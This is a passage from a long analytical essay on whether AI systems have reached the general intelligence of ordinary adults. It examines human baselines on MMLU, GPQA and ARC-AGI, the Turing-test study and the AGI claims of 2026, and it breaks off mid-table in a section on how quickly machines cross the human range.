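On each benchmark, the model scored above the non-expert level but far below the expert level. In 2020, someone could have cited the same paper to claim that machines had overtaken people or to deny it. Models have since reached the expert level too. Romero and colleagues report scores of about 90 percent on MMLU by late 2024, and later scores of 85 to 88 percent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA questions on which experts average about 70 percent.

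The two figures of about 34 percent come from very different groups of people. The MMLU figure comes from online workers with no special training. The GPQA figure comes from non-experts who had doctorates in other fields or were studying for them, could search the web freely, and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. GPQA therefore has no baseline for ordinary adults, who would probably score little better than chance.

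The expert figures don't describe any single person either. The MMLU paper estimates its figure from the scores of the top 5 percent of candidates in real examinations, and from guesses where those scores weren't available. Each GPQA expert answered questions in their own field. A chemist who scored 65 percent in chemistry and the non-expert average of 34 percent in biology and physics would score about 44 percent overall, if the three fields had equal numbers of questions. That is much closer to GPT-4's score than 65 percent is.

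### Solved by someone

The ARC Prize Foundation instead uses puzzles that require almost no knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions to check that people could solve the puzzles. Participants received $115 to $150 for coming and $5 for each puzzle they solved.

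When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, it reported two scores for this panel. The panel's average was 60 percent, but it also received a score of 100 percent because each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. No single person earned the 100 percent score, since the average participant tried about 33 of the 1,848 test grids and no one could have shown that they could solve them all.

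The equivalent figure for the earlier ARC-AGI-1 was 98 percent, but that was one actual person's score. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, points out that listing 98 and 100 percent side by side makes the newer test look slightly easier for people, although its makers designed it to be harder.

Even the average depends on what one counts. Chollet and colleagues report success rates of 62, 66 and 75 percent for different ways of counting tasks and attempts. The LessWrong poster puts the average at 53 percent or lower for the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems, because nine or ten people tried a typical task and about 4.8 solved it.

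Some puzzles may also have passed the two-person rule by luck. If only one adult in ten can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two will succeed and the puzzle will be accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹).

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. Players get no instructions and have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve 100 percent of them. This again means that at least two people, out of about ten members of the public, finished each game on their first try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, including these:

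| Game | People who tried | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of those who tried succeeded. The foundation keeps the remaining 110 games private, and they are harder for both people and machines. "Humans can solve every game" is therefore true of humans as a group, but a typical participant would probably fail most of them.

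The scoring sets a high standard too. For each level of a game, the foundation's human baseline is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it. If five out of ten people complete a level, the baseline is the third best of the ten. A machine's score for the level is the baseline divided by the machine's number of moves, with the result squared. By this formula, a person who finished every game but always needed twice as many moves as the baseline would score 25 percent. So a machine could score well below 100 percent and still do better than most of the people who took part.

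The panels provide some evidence for the shared-capacity claim. The participants had no training in these puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between success and occupation or experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. People from many backgrounds can evidently work out unfamiliar rules. But the participants were people in California who signed up for a paid session, and their results show that a typical person often fails a given puzzle.

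### The median on ten tasks

A test of general intelligence needs many tasks, and this creates a problem even if the sample is perfect. Only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves. That share is exact, as the following argument shows:

1. For each person, draw 11 independent numbers from the same bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Call them *Z*₀, *Z*₁ and so on up to *Z*₁₀.
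2. Let the person's score on task *i* be (*Z*ᵢ − *Z*₀) / √2. The difference has a variance of 2, so dividing it by √2 gives each score a variance of 1.
3. Any two scores have only *Z*₀ in common. It contributes half of the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5, as required.
4. The median score on each task is 0. A person is above it on task *i* if *Z*ᵢ is greater than *Z*₀, and above it on all ten tasks if *Z*₀ is the lowest of the 11 numbers.
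5. Each of the 11 numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1/11.

With *k* tasks, the same argument gives 1/(*k* + 1). One person in 21 would be above the median on all 20 tasks, and one in 101 on all 100. If the correlation is 0.4 instead of 0.5, about 6 percent of people are above the median on all ten tasks. Requiring "at least the median on everything" therefore excludes more than nine people in ten when there are ten or more tasks, even though it sounds like a description of an ordinary person.

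One remedy is to allow gaps. In the argument above, the number of tasks on which a person beats the median is the number of *Z*s that are greater than *Z*₀, and this is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The share of people who pass is then easy to work out:

| Tasks on which a person must beat the median | Share who pass if abilities are unrelated | Share who pass if each correlation is 0.5 |
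|---|---|---|
| all 10 | 0.1 percent | 9 percent |
| at least 9 | 1 percent | 18 percent |
| at least 8 | 5 percent | 27 percent |
| at least 7 | 17 percent | 36 percent |
| at least 5 | 62 percent | 55 percent |

To let most people pass, the examiner has to excuse below-median results on half of the tasks. But counting these results ignores how far below the median they fall, so someone just below the median on five tasks would be graded the same as someone who cannot do those five at all.

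Averaging the ten scores solves the first problem, because about half of all people have an average above the median. It makes the second problem worse, because high scores on some abilities can hide a complete failure on another. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities 10 percent of the total. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with full marks for everything else would score 90 percent and still be unable to learn a job, because it would forget each day's training by the next day.

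A minimum score on each task would catch that failure, but it has to be very low for ordinary people to pass. Suppose nine people in ten reach the minimum on each task. With correlations of 0.5 between task scores, about 40 percent of people would fall below the minimum on at least one of the ten tasks. If only one person in 200 fell below the minimum on each task, at most 5 percent would fail overall (10 × 0.5 percent), whatever the correlations.

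The fairest rule for an ordinary human level would probably require a machine to have an average score near the human median and to meet a very low minimum on each task. This allows a machine the weaknesses that ordinary people have but excludes one that lacks an ability nearly everyone has. Researchers need a large sample to set that minimum, because ten people are too few to show which score only one person in 200 falls below.

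### Failing for reasons other than ability

A low score may not mean that a person or a machine lacks the ability being tested. Chomsky distinguished knowing a language from using it, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, extends this distinction to other abilities. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is how it behaves when someone tests it. For example, English speakers sometimes say "swimmed", although they know the right form.

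Developmental psychologists have had to separate what babies know from what they can do, because babies can't answer questions. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float in the air than at objects resting on a surface. Apparently they expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well rather than because they don't know about gravity.

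The same method can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might only be because their throats are unsuited to it. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it much more likely that he lacked the ability to learn a language.

People in a baseline study can fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 sessions had about 20 minutes for each game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six. Many people evidently gave up early. They earned $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, so it made sense to move on from a hard one. The foundation excluded some who rushed through the games with little effort. The 42 percent success rate may therefore be well below what the same people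 could have achieved with more time or a better reason to persist.

Machines fail for such reasons too. Firestone notes that image-recognition programs often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually answer as they like. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the AI model Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself but 97 percent with a harness, a surrounding program that helped it keep track of earlier moves. The same harness made no difference in another game. The first failure might be like the baby's with the dropped toy, and the second like Nim's with grammar. But the harness's designers had developed it on a few of the public games, so some of the ability behind the 97 percent may have been theirs.

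Success can also be misleading. ARC-AGI puzzles represent each colour by a number, and the foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Its training data probably included such puzzles, so its score may partly reflect familiarity. People, too, bring experience to a test. Someone who has played hundreds of video games will explore a new one more cleverly than someone who has played none.

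Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and otherwise fitting the task to each. For example, researchers can blur a machine's picture where human vision would be blurred, or give people the machine's list of labels. Identical conditions can be unfair, because a fast computer can meet a time limit that no person could, and a machine without vision can't take a test on paper.

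Someone could abuse this distinction by explaining away every failure as a problem of performance, as Jacotot did by blaming his pupils' will. To prevent this, testers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again, as the researchers did with Nim. If the failure persists after several such attempts, the best explanation is that the ability is missing. This rule should apply equally to people and machines, so we can't excuse a person's mistake as tiredness while treating a machine's as proof that it understands nothing, or the reverse.

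Tools make the ordinary human level harder to define. Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, since its users will have both. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The tools should count when measuring how useful a system is, but a test of whether it has the general capacity of ordinary people should give those people the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues' own rule of equal conditions suggests.

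### Testing a fair sample of adults

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a comparison close to the one needed to test the democratising thesis. They would give the same private tasks to the machine and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults, then report what percentage of the sample the machine beats on each faculty. Everyone in the sample would need an upper secondary education, because many real situations call for knowledge that people usually gain at school. This requirement is reasonable for judging usefulness, but it excludes many ordinary adults, especially older people and people in poor countries. Burnell and colleagues also say that good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking. The human and machine profiles in their paper are hypothetical.

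Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world's population as the reference group. They propose a scale on which each level is a fixed number of times harder than the last. If that number is 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that only one in 100 can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they start from published results, such as those of international school tests, and use language models to estimate how everyone else would have done.

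The researchers checked the method by giving the models one subgroup's results, such as those of younger people, and asking them to estimate the results of the whole sample. For a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points, compared with almost 7 when the subgroup's own results were used as the estimate. For an international test of schoolchildren in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. These estimates also correlated less well with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted results did (about 0.83), so the models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse. Estimating results for the whole world from these samples is an even larger extrapolation, and nobody can check it without testing the people who are missing.

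Testing ordinary adults directly would be more reliable, and for a single country it need not be very expensive. At ARC Prize's rate of about $130 a session, testing 1,000 adults would cost about $130,000 in basic fees. By comparison, running one advanced AI model through all of ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

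## Do current AI systems have the general intelligence that ordinary people have?

Nobody has compared an AI system with a representative sample of adults across a wide range of abilities. Chen and colleagues think we can answer the question without such a study, because we never require one before calling a person intelligent. They concluded in February 2026 that large language models already have general intelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, but several objections to their argument do not depend on how good the models are.

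### The argument from equal treatment

The argument, which Daily Nous quotes in part, runs as follows:

1. We do not look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer their general intelligence from how they behave, talk and solve problems.
2. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
3. Current models have supplied more of this evidence than we ask of any individual person.
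4. We should judge machines by the same standard as people.
5. So current models have general intelligence.

According to Johnson, Chen and his co-authors sorted the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that the leading models had reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third.

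Most people never reach expert level, so on the democratising thesis a machine does not need to reach it to have human-level intelligence. Expert results are extra evidence, but a machine that achieves them may still lack ordinary abilities that any human expert has.

Chen and colleagues answer many objections by pointing to people who have the supposed defect and are still intelligent. They compare the falsehoods that models state confidently to people's false memories. In response to the objection that models have no bodies, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Others object that models need far more examples than children do, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one year. These replies rely on the democratising thesis because they assume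 that people with all sorts of limitations have general intelligence.

The chess example is the weakest because it measures only how well someone ends up playing. General intelligence also includes the capacity to learn. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a large language model trains on trillions. Elisa Freschi, a commenter on Daily Nous, argued that such a large gap suggests the two learn differently, with babies recognising patterns and models depending on the quantity of data.

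Each defect may also be compatible with general intelligence when everything else is in place, but it does not follow that all of them together are. Hawking could barely move, but he remembered yesterday's work and chose his own projects. Another commenter, David Duffy, compared models that cannot recall earlier conversations to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but those people can see, move and want things.

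### What the Turing test measured

For the first level, the *Nature* comment cites a test in which people judged GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to be the human 73 percent of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the experiment. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the comment.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. The interrogator then had to decide which one was human, so random guessing would pick the machine half of the time.

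The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to pass as human and background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. As a check, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

| System | Persona | How often interrogators took it for the human |
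|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38 percent |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36 percent |
| ELIZA | no | 23 percent |
| GPT-4o | no | 21 percent |

Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with 205 people and 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for LLaMa and 17 percent for ELIZA.

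The human opponents were ordinary people, so the result is more relevant to the democratising thesis than an olympiad medal is. But the test is only a loose measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with or without the persona, yet the persona doubled its success. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could solve problems that ELIZA could not represent.

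The interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, so they were mostly not looking for intelligence. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model had to appear less knowledgeable than it was. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems.

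Jones and Bergen answer the suspicion that the models relied on tricks by arguing that a model has to seem more human than half of its real opponents, which slang alone would not achieve. That is a fair reply, and the models did keep up a conversation on whatever subject the interrogator chose. However, the human witnesses were not told to play an introverted 19-year-old, and they might have done better with that instruction. The study is good evidence that models can converse like ordinary people for 15 minutes. We need other tests to find out whether they can also learn and solve new problems.

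### Why it matters that a speaker is human

Equal treatment assumes that the same behaviour is equally good evidence whether a person or a computer produces it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin denied this in a comment on Daily Nous. We call other people intelligent because we think they are doing something similar to what we do. When we hear a person talk sense, we also know that the person has a human brain, grew up and went to school, and these facts support that belief. A computer that gives the same answers lacks this background.

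Maudlin compares this to judging fruit. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit, and that this apple might be one of them, a glance would no longer be enough, and it would not be prejudice to look more closely.

The democratising thesis makes this reply stronger. Suppose that a speaker with general intelligence is three times as likely to do well in a short conversation as a speaker without it. A good conversation then multiplies the odds that the speaker has general intelligence by three. With invented starting figures, the results are:

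| Speaker | Chance before the conversation | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| An adult, if 99 percent of adults have general intelligence | 99 percent | 99.7 percent |
| An adult, if one in 1,000 has it | 0.1 percent | 0.3 percent |
| A new kind of machine | 10 percent | 25 percent |

We can credit a stranger with general intelligence after a few sentences because nearly all adults have it, and the sentences add very little evidence. If only geniuses had it, we would still be almost certain after the same few sentences that the stranger lacked it. Chen and colleagues are right that we accept little evidence for people, but wrong to treat that amount as the standard of proof. The standard is how confident we are after considering the evidence, and a machine that is less likely to have general intelligence at the outset needs more evidence to reach the same confidence.

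In this example, reaching a 99.7 percent probability that the machine has general intelligence takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 2,700. Eight independent successes that each triple the odds would be enough, since 3 to the eighth power is 6,561. But engineers trained the machine on human writing, so it might talk well even without general intelligence. If each success were only 1.2 times as likely with general intelligence as without it, 44 successes would be needed. They would also have to be independent, and twenty examinations that all resemble the training text may provide little more evidence than one.

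A defender can accept all this but reply that models have had far more than eight successes, in many fields, while we rarely test a person in more than a few. Familiarity also changes the probability we start with before any test. We know that general intelligence is common among humans because we have watched many people handle all kinds of problems. Millions of people now use language models every day, and copies of one model are much more alike than two humans are, so we can learn a lot about the rest from one copy.

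No amount of output would persuade Maudlin. He points out that, in principle, a large enough look-up table could list a good reply to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test and understand nothing. This refutes the idea that intelligence is simply the right behaviour. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, because no such table could exist. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁸⁶ possible messages of 60 characters, while the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those messages are gibberish, but a conversation contains many messages, and even the sensible conversations are far too numerous to list. We can therefore rule out such a table as the explanation when a real machine answers well.

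Maudlin replies that language models show an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the universe. This reply assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He also says we do not understand how our own brains produce intelligent behaviour, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. We understand neither process well, so it is hard to show that they differ in the way that matters. We can still test a model on problems its training did not prepare it for, where imitation should help least.

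### Benchmarks and flexibility

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also find such problems missing from the case for AGI. They argue that researchers originally used "AGI" to mean robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are a poor substitute, especially now that companies train models on very similar material.

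In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them. They also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, so they had learned more than a list of answers, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Success on new examples of a familiar task is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence than success on an unfamiliar kind of task.

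The three also report a study in which people and language models rated how reliable news sources were. The models often gave the same ratings as the people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back or express less confidence, while the models answered confidently. If the two groups use different methods, they may agree on the tested cases and disagree elsewhere, which is a good reason to test more widely. The difference doesn't show that the models' method is unintelligent, and many ordinary people are overconfident about the news too.

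Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and a finding that few firms earn much from it. But profits also depend on prices, habits and how quickly firms reorganise their work, so a country full of intelligent people could still have a stagnant economy.

### From under 1 percent to 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, is closer to what the critics ask for, and its results in spring 2026 supported them. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. The models identified what a move did but missed the general rule, treated the game as a different one from their training data, or completed a level without learning how the game worked. Both were newer than the models that had supposedly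 reached the expert level by February.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores under two set-ups. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9 percent when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories with a method OpenAI had designed.

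The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports that compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol played in the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, so that is the fairer figure for comparing the models, and it is still a large improvement. For a comparison with people, the second set-up is arguably fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Lack of memory seems to have been Astra's main handicap. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent in the second set-up, 34 points more than in the standard one at maximum effort.

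In the second set-up, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline counts only people who completed the level, so Astra did better than most of the successful players as well as the many who never finished. On this benchmark, Astra is clearly above the level of an ordinary adult who plays under the same conditions.

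Once a model had worked out a game's rules, it usually needed about as many moves as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more, even after they began to win. Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. When the testers also let it write and run programs, it built tools for particular games. In one maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not compare Astra's result using programs with theirs.

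This is much better evidence of flexibility than an examination result, and it counters the claim that models can only recombine familiar material in familiar tests. It is still limited, because the games always respond in the same way to the same move and each has a fixed goal, unlike most problems in life. Companies could also have trained their models on games like the 25 public ones. Astra might then, like the pigeons, have succeeded with new examples of a kind of task it already knew, though a far more demanding one. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

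### The claims of September 2026

Two executives whose companies profit from the belief that AGI has arrived were less cautious. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), and welcomed people to the AGI era. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Brockman was suggesting that people may one day look back on Astra as the beginning, though he also said he thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

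AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or named a test. The society, an organisation of researchers in the field, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For Turing's imitation game, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

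The comparison also shows how easily people can combine the achievements of several machines. In the same weeks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra helped check the proof, but a different, unreleased model had produced it. Likewise, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, while other models won the olympiad medals. A composite machine that matches the best AI system on every task is as imaginary as the composite human. Evidence that a machine has the general intelligence of an ordinary person has to come from a single system.

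Some proposed tests require much more than ordinary intelligence. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel Prize-level discoveries, and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Hardly any human could do eight, so failing the test would not show that Astra lacks the general intelligence that ordinary people have.

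Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that specialists disagreed too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes generality from level of ability, and thinks the first large language models were general though barely articulate. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that those early models would one day count as the first examples of AGI. His reason is that predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of almost everything people write about.

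If he is right, AI systems became general before they reached the ordinary human level, which they may not have reached yet. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, complained to Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But a machine that can do whatever an accomplished researcher asks of it has passed the ordinary level on those tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than these models need. His objection is harder to answer because it concerns learning itself.

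Shane Legg's minimal AGI is the threshold closest to the democratising thesis, since it requires an AI to do what people typically can. According to Inc. Russia, in late November 2026 he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, so he evidently does not think it is here yet.

### A proof and a driving lesson

By then, the superhuman level of evidence was also in dispute. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The first version of the proof had more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed a series of successful technical checks within a week. Mathematicians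 still had to understand the result, and the institute that offers a prize for a proof had not yet recognised this one.

Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant. Yann LeCun responded by comparing AI with ordinary people. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he points out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. He adds that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

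Other users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The first objection is partly right, since a learner driver already knows how objects move and what pedestrians want. But most of that experience did not involve driving, and applying it in a car takes the kind of flexibility that LeCun says machines lack. Driving is still a doubtful test of general intelligence, because blindness prevents people from driving without making them less intelligent.

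Current AI systems also have gaps in non-physical work. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on research-level mathematics problems and 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer. Most office workers could solve none of the mathematics problems, but they do much of what the computer test covers every day. Without a human baseline, though, we cannot say how they would score on that test.

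In November, Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, tried Anthropic's newer model Claude Fable 5.2 for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked it to turn a small keyboard with lights into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. It read the code that controls the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first attempt. He concluded that the model "almost" met his standard, which was to be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks, although no longer through simple errors. A machine can fall short of most experts and still do better than most adults, so his verdict is compatible with the model having reached the ordinary level on much of this work.

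### An intelligence with a strange shape

It may be a mistake to ask whether a machine has reached the human level if it can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot do what a child does. The philosopher P. D. Magnus takes this view in *Turing cycles*. He calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of related abilities, and says the answer to the question in the *Nature* comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. These abilities mostly come together in people, so a single name for them does little harm, but we have to ask about each one separately when we assess machines.

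Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 10 in driving, and a person scores 40 and 80. If mathematics counts for 80 percent of the total, the machine wins 78 to 48. If driving counts for 80 percent, the person wins 72 to 27. Which of them is more intelligent overall therefore depends on the weights someone chooses.

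They call human intelligence familiar and AI intelligence strange, meaning only that AI has a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from ours. So a bizarre mistake on one kind of task does not show that a machine lacks general intelligence. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it, but optical illusions fool people too, and we do not conclude that people are unintelligent. Nor does success on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, show that a machine has general intelligence.

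Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out ranking every mind on a single scale, but it does not rule out a threshold for general intelligence. In Rawls's example, points in two dimensions can all lie inside a circle without all lying on one line. Similarly, a person and a machine could both have enough breadth and depth to count as generally intelligent, with neither ranking above the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad enough range of goals in a broad enough range of environments. By that description, the best systems of late 2026 have a strong claim to general intelligence, at least for problems that reach them as text, images or code.

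To have the general intelligence of ordinary people, a machine would need every mental ability that nearly everyone has. Current systems are most likely to fall short in lasting learning, on which GPT-5 scored zero in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025. Astra does better within a game by keeping notes or its earlier reasoning. But each game ends within a session, while a new employee has to build on what she learned months earlier. To test whether a machine can do that, researchers would have to give it and a group of ordinary adults the same unfamiliar job for several months.

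## What does reaching the ordinary human level say about a system's dangers and effects?

A machine could learn, reason and solve new problems as well as an ordinary adult and still be unable to design a vaccine, a weapon or a better machine. For this reason, one LessWrong commenter wanted a definition of AGI to exclude most humans. The commenter argued that people with rare abilities do everything that makes humanity interesting, so a definition that most people meet leaves out what people fear.

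### Rare abilities and many copies

A few scientists produce a large share of discoveries, which supports the objection. But if many people can sometimes replace a genius, as Merton's study of Kelvin suggests, many copies of an ordinary mind might too. A company can make as many copies of a program as its computers can run.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of a machine that works as well as an ordinary office worker but ten times as fast. Running all 168 hours of the week, each copy would do the work of 42 people who work about 40 hours each (168 / 40 × 10). Together the copies would do the work of 42 million people, more than are employed in the United Kingdom. The company could also give every copy what one of them had learned, while 42 million people would each need training.

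Some serious harms require only ordinary ability in large amounts. A government that wants to read all its citizens' letters needs a huge number of clerks, and some of them will refuse or tell others about it. Most adults can easily read a letter and note what it says about the government, so a machine at their level could do the whole job, and the government would no longer need the clerks' cooperation.

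Having many ordinary minds helps less when success depends on a few very hard steps. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Strong young players advised them, but he still won. The objection therefore still holds for discoveries that no number of ordinary minds could make.

The LessWrong poster replied that the dangers people have read about come from superintelligence. The poster cited Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, which is about superintelligence, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that attributes human extinction to superintelligent machines. On this view, AGI at the ordinary human level serves as an early warning. But the warning helps only if people have enough time to act before machines get from that level to the dangerous one.

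### Einstein and the village idiot

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a well-known reason to expect very little time. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes two ways to draw intelligence as a line. Because we deal only with other humans in daily life, the line seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He prefers a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost together, and a lot of empty space to the right. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, such as a hippocampus and a cerebellum, that they differ at most by "engine tweaks", and that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

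The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. The diagram's line shows the distance between brain designs, but Hofstadter may have been thinking of what people achieve with their brains. As a picture of designs, the line fits the shared-capacity claim, because its large gap is between chimpanzees and people.

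In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds". He expected that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would take longer than improving it until it was much smarter than any human. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't discuss how long a machine would take to cross the range of human intelligence.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, describes an argument that she calls only superficially plausible. It holds that if the slowest and the sharpest humans have almost identical brains, the range of human intelligence must be narrow, and AI will probably cross it "in a blink" rather than spend years "being employable but cognitively limited".

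The weak step is inferring that because human brains are similar, a better one would be easy to engineer. AI Impacts points out that you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece, but this doesn't mean you can improve it by adding a random piece. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and some may lower people's intelligence while leaving the brain's design almost unchanged. An engineer who had built the less able brain might still not know how to build the more able one. At the extreme, a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same structure as a healthy one, yet nobody would say that the two are a small step apart.

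### From beginner to champion

In 2020, Grace and her colleague Rick Korzekwa looked up how long machines had taken to cross the human range in particular tasks. They found these times:

| Task | From first attempt to beginner | From beginner to the top of the human range |
|---|---|---|
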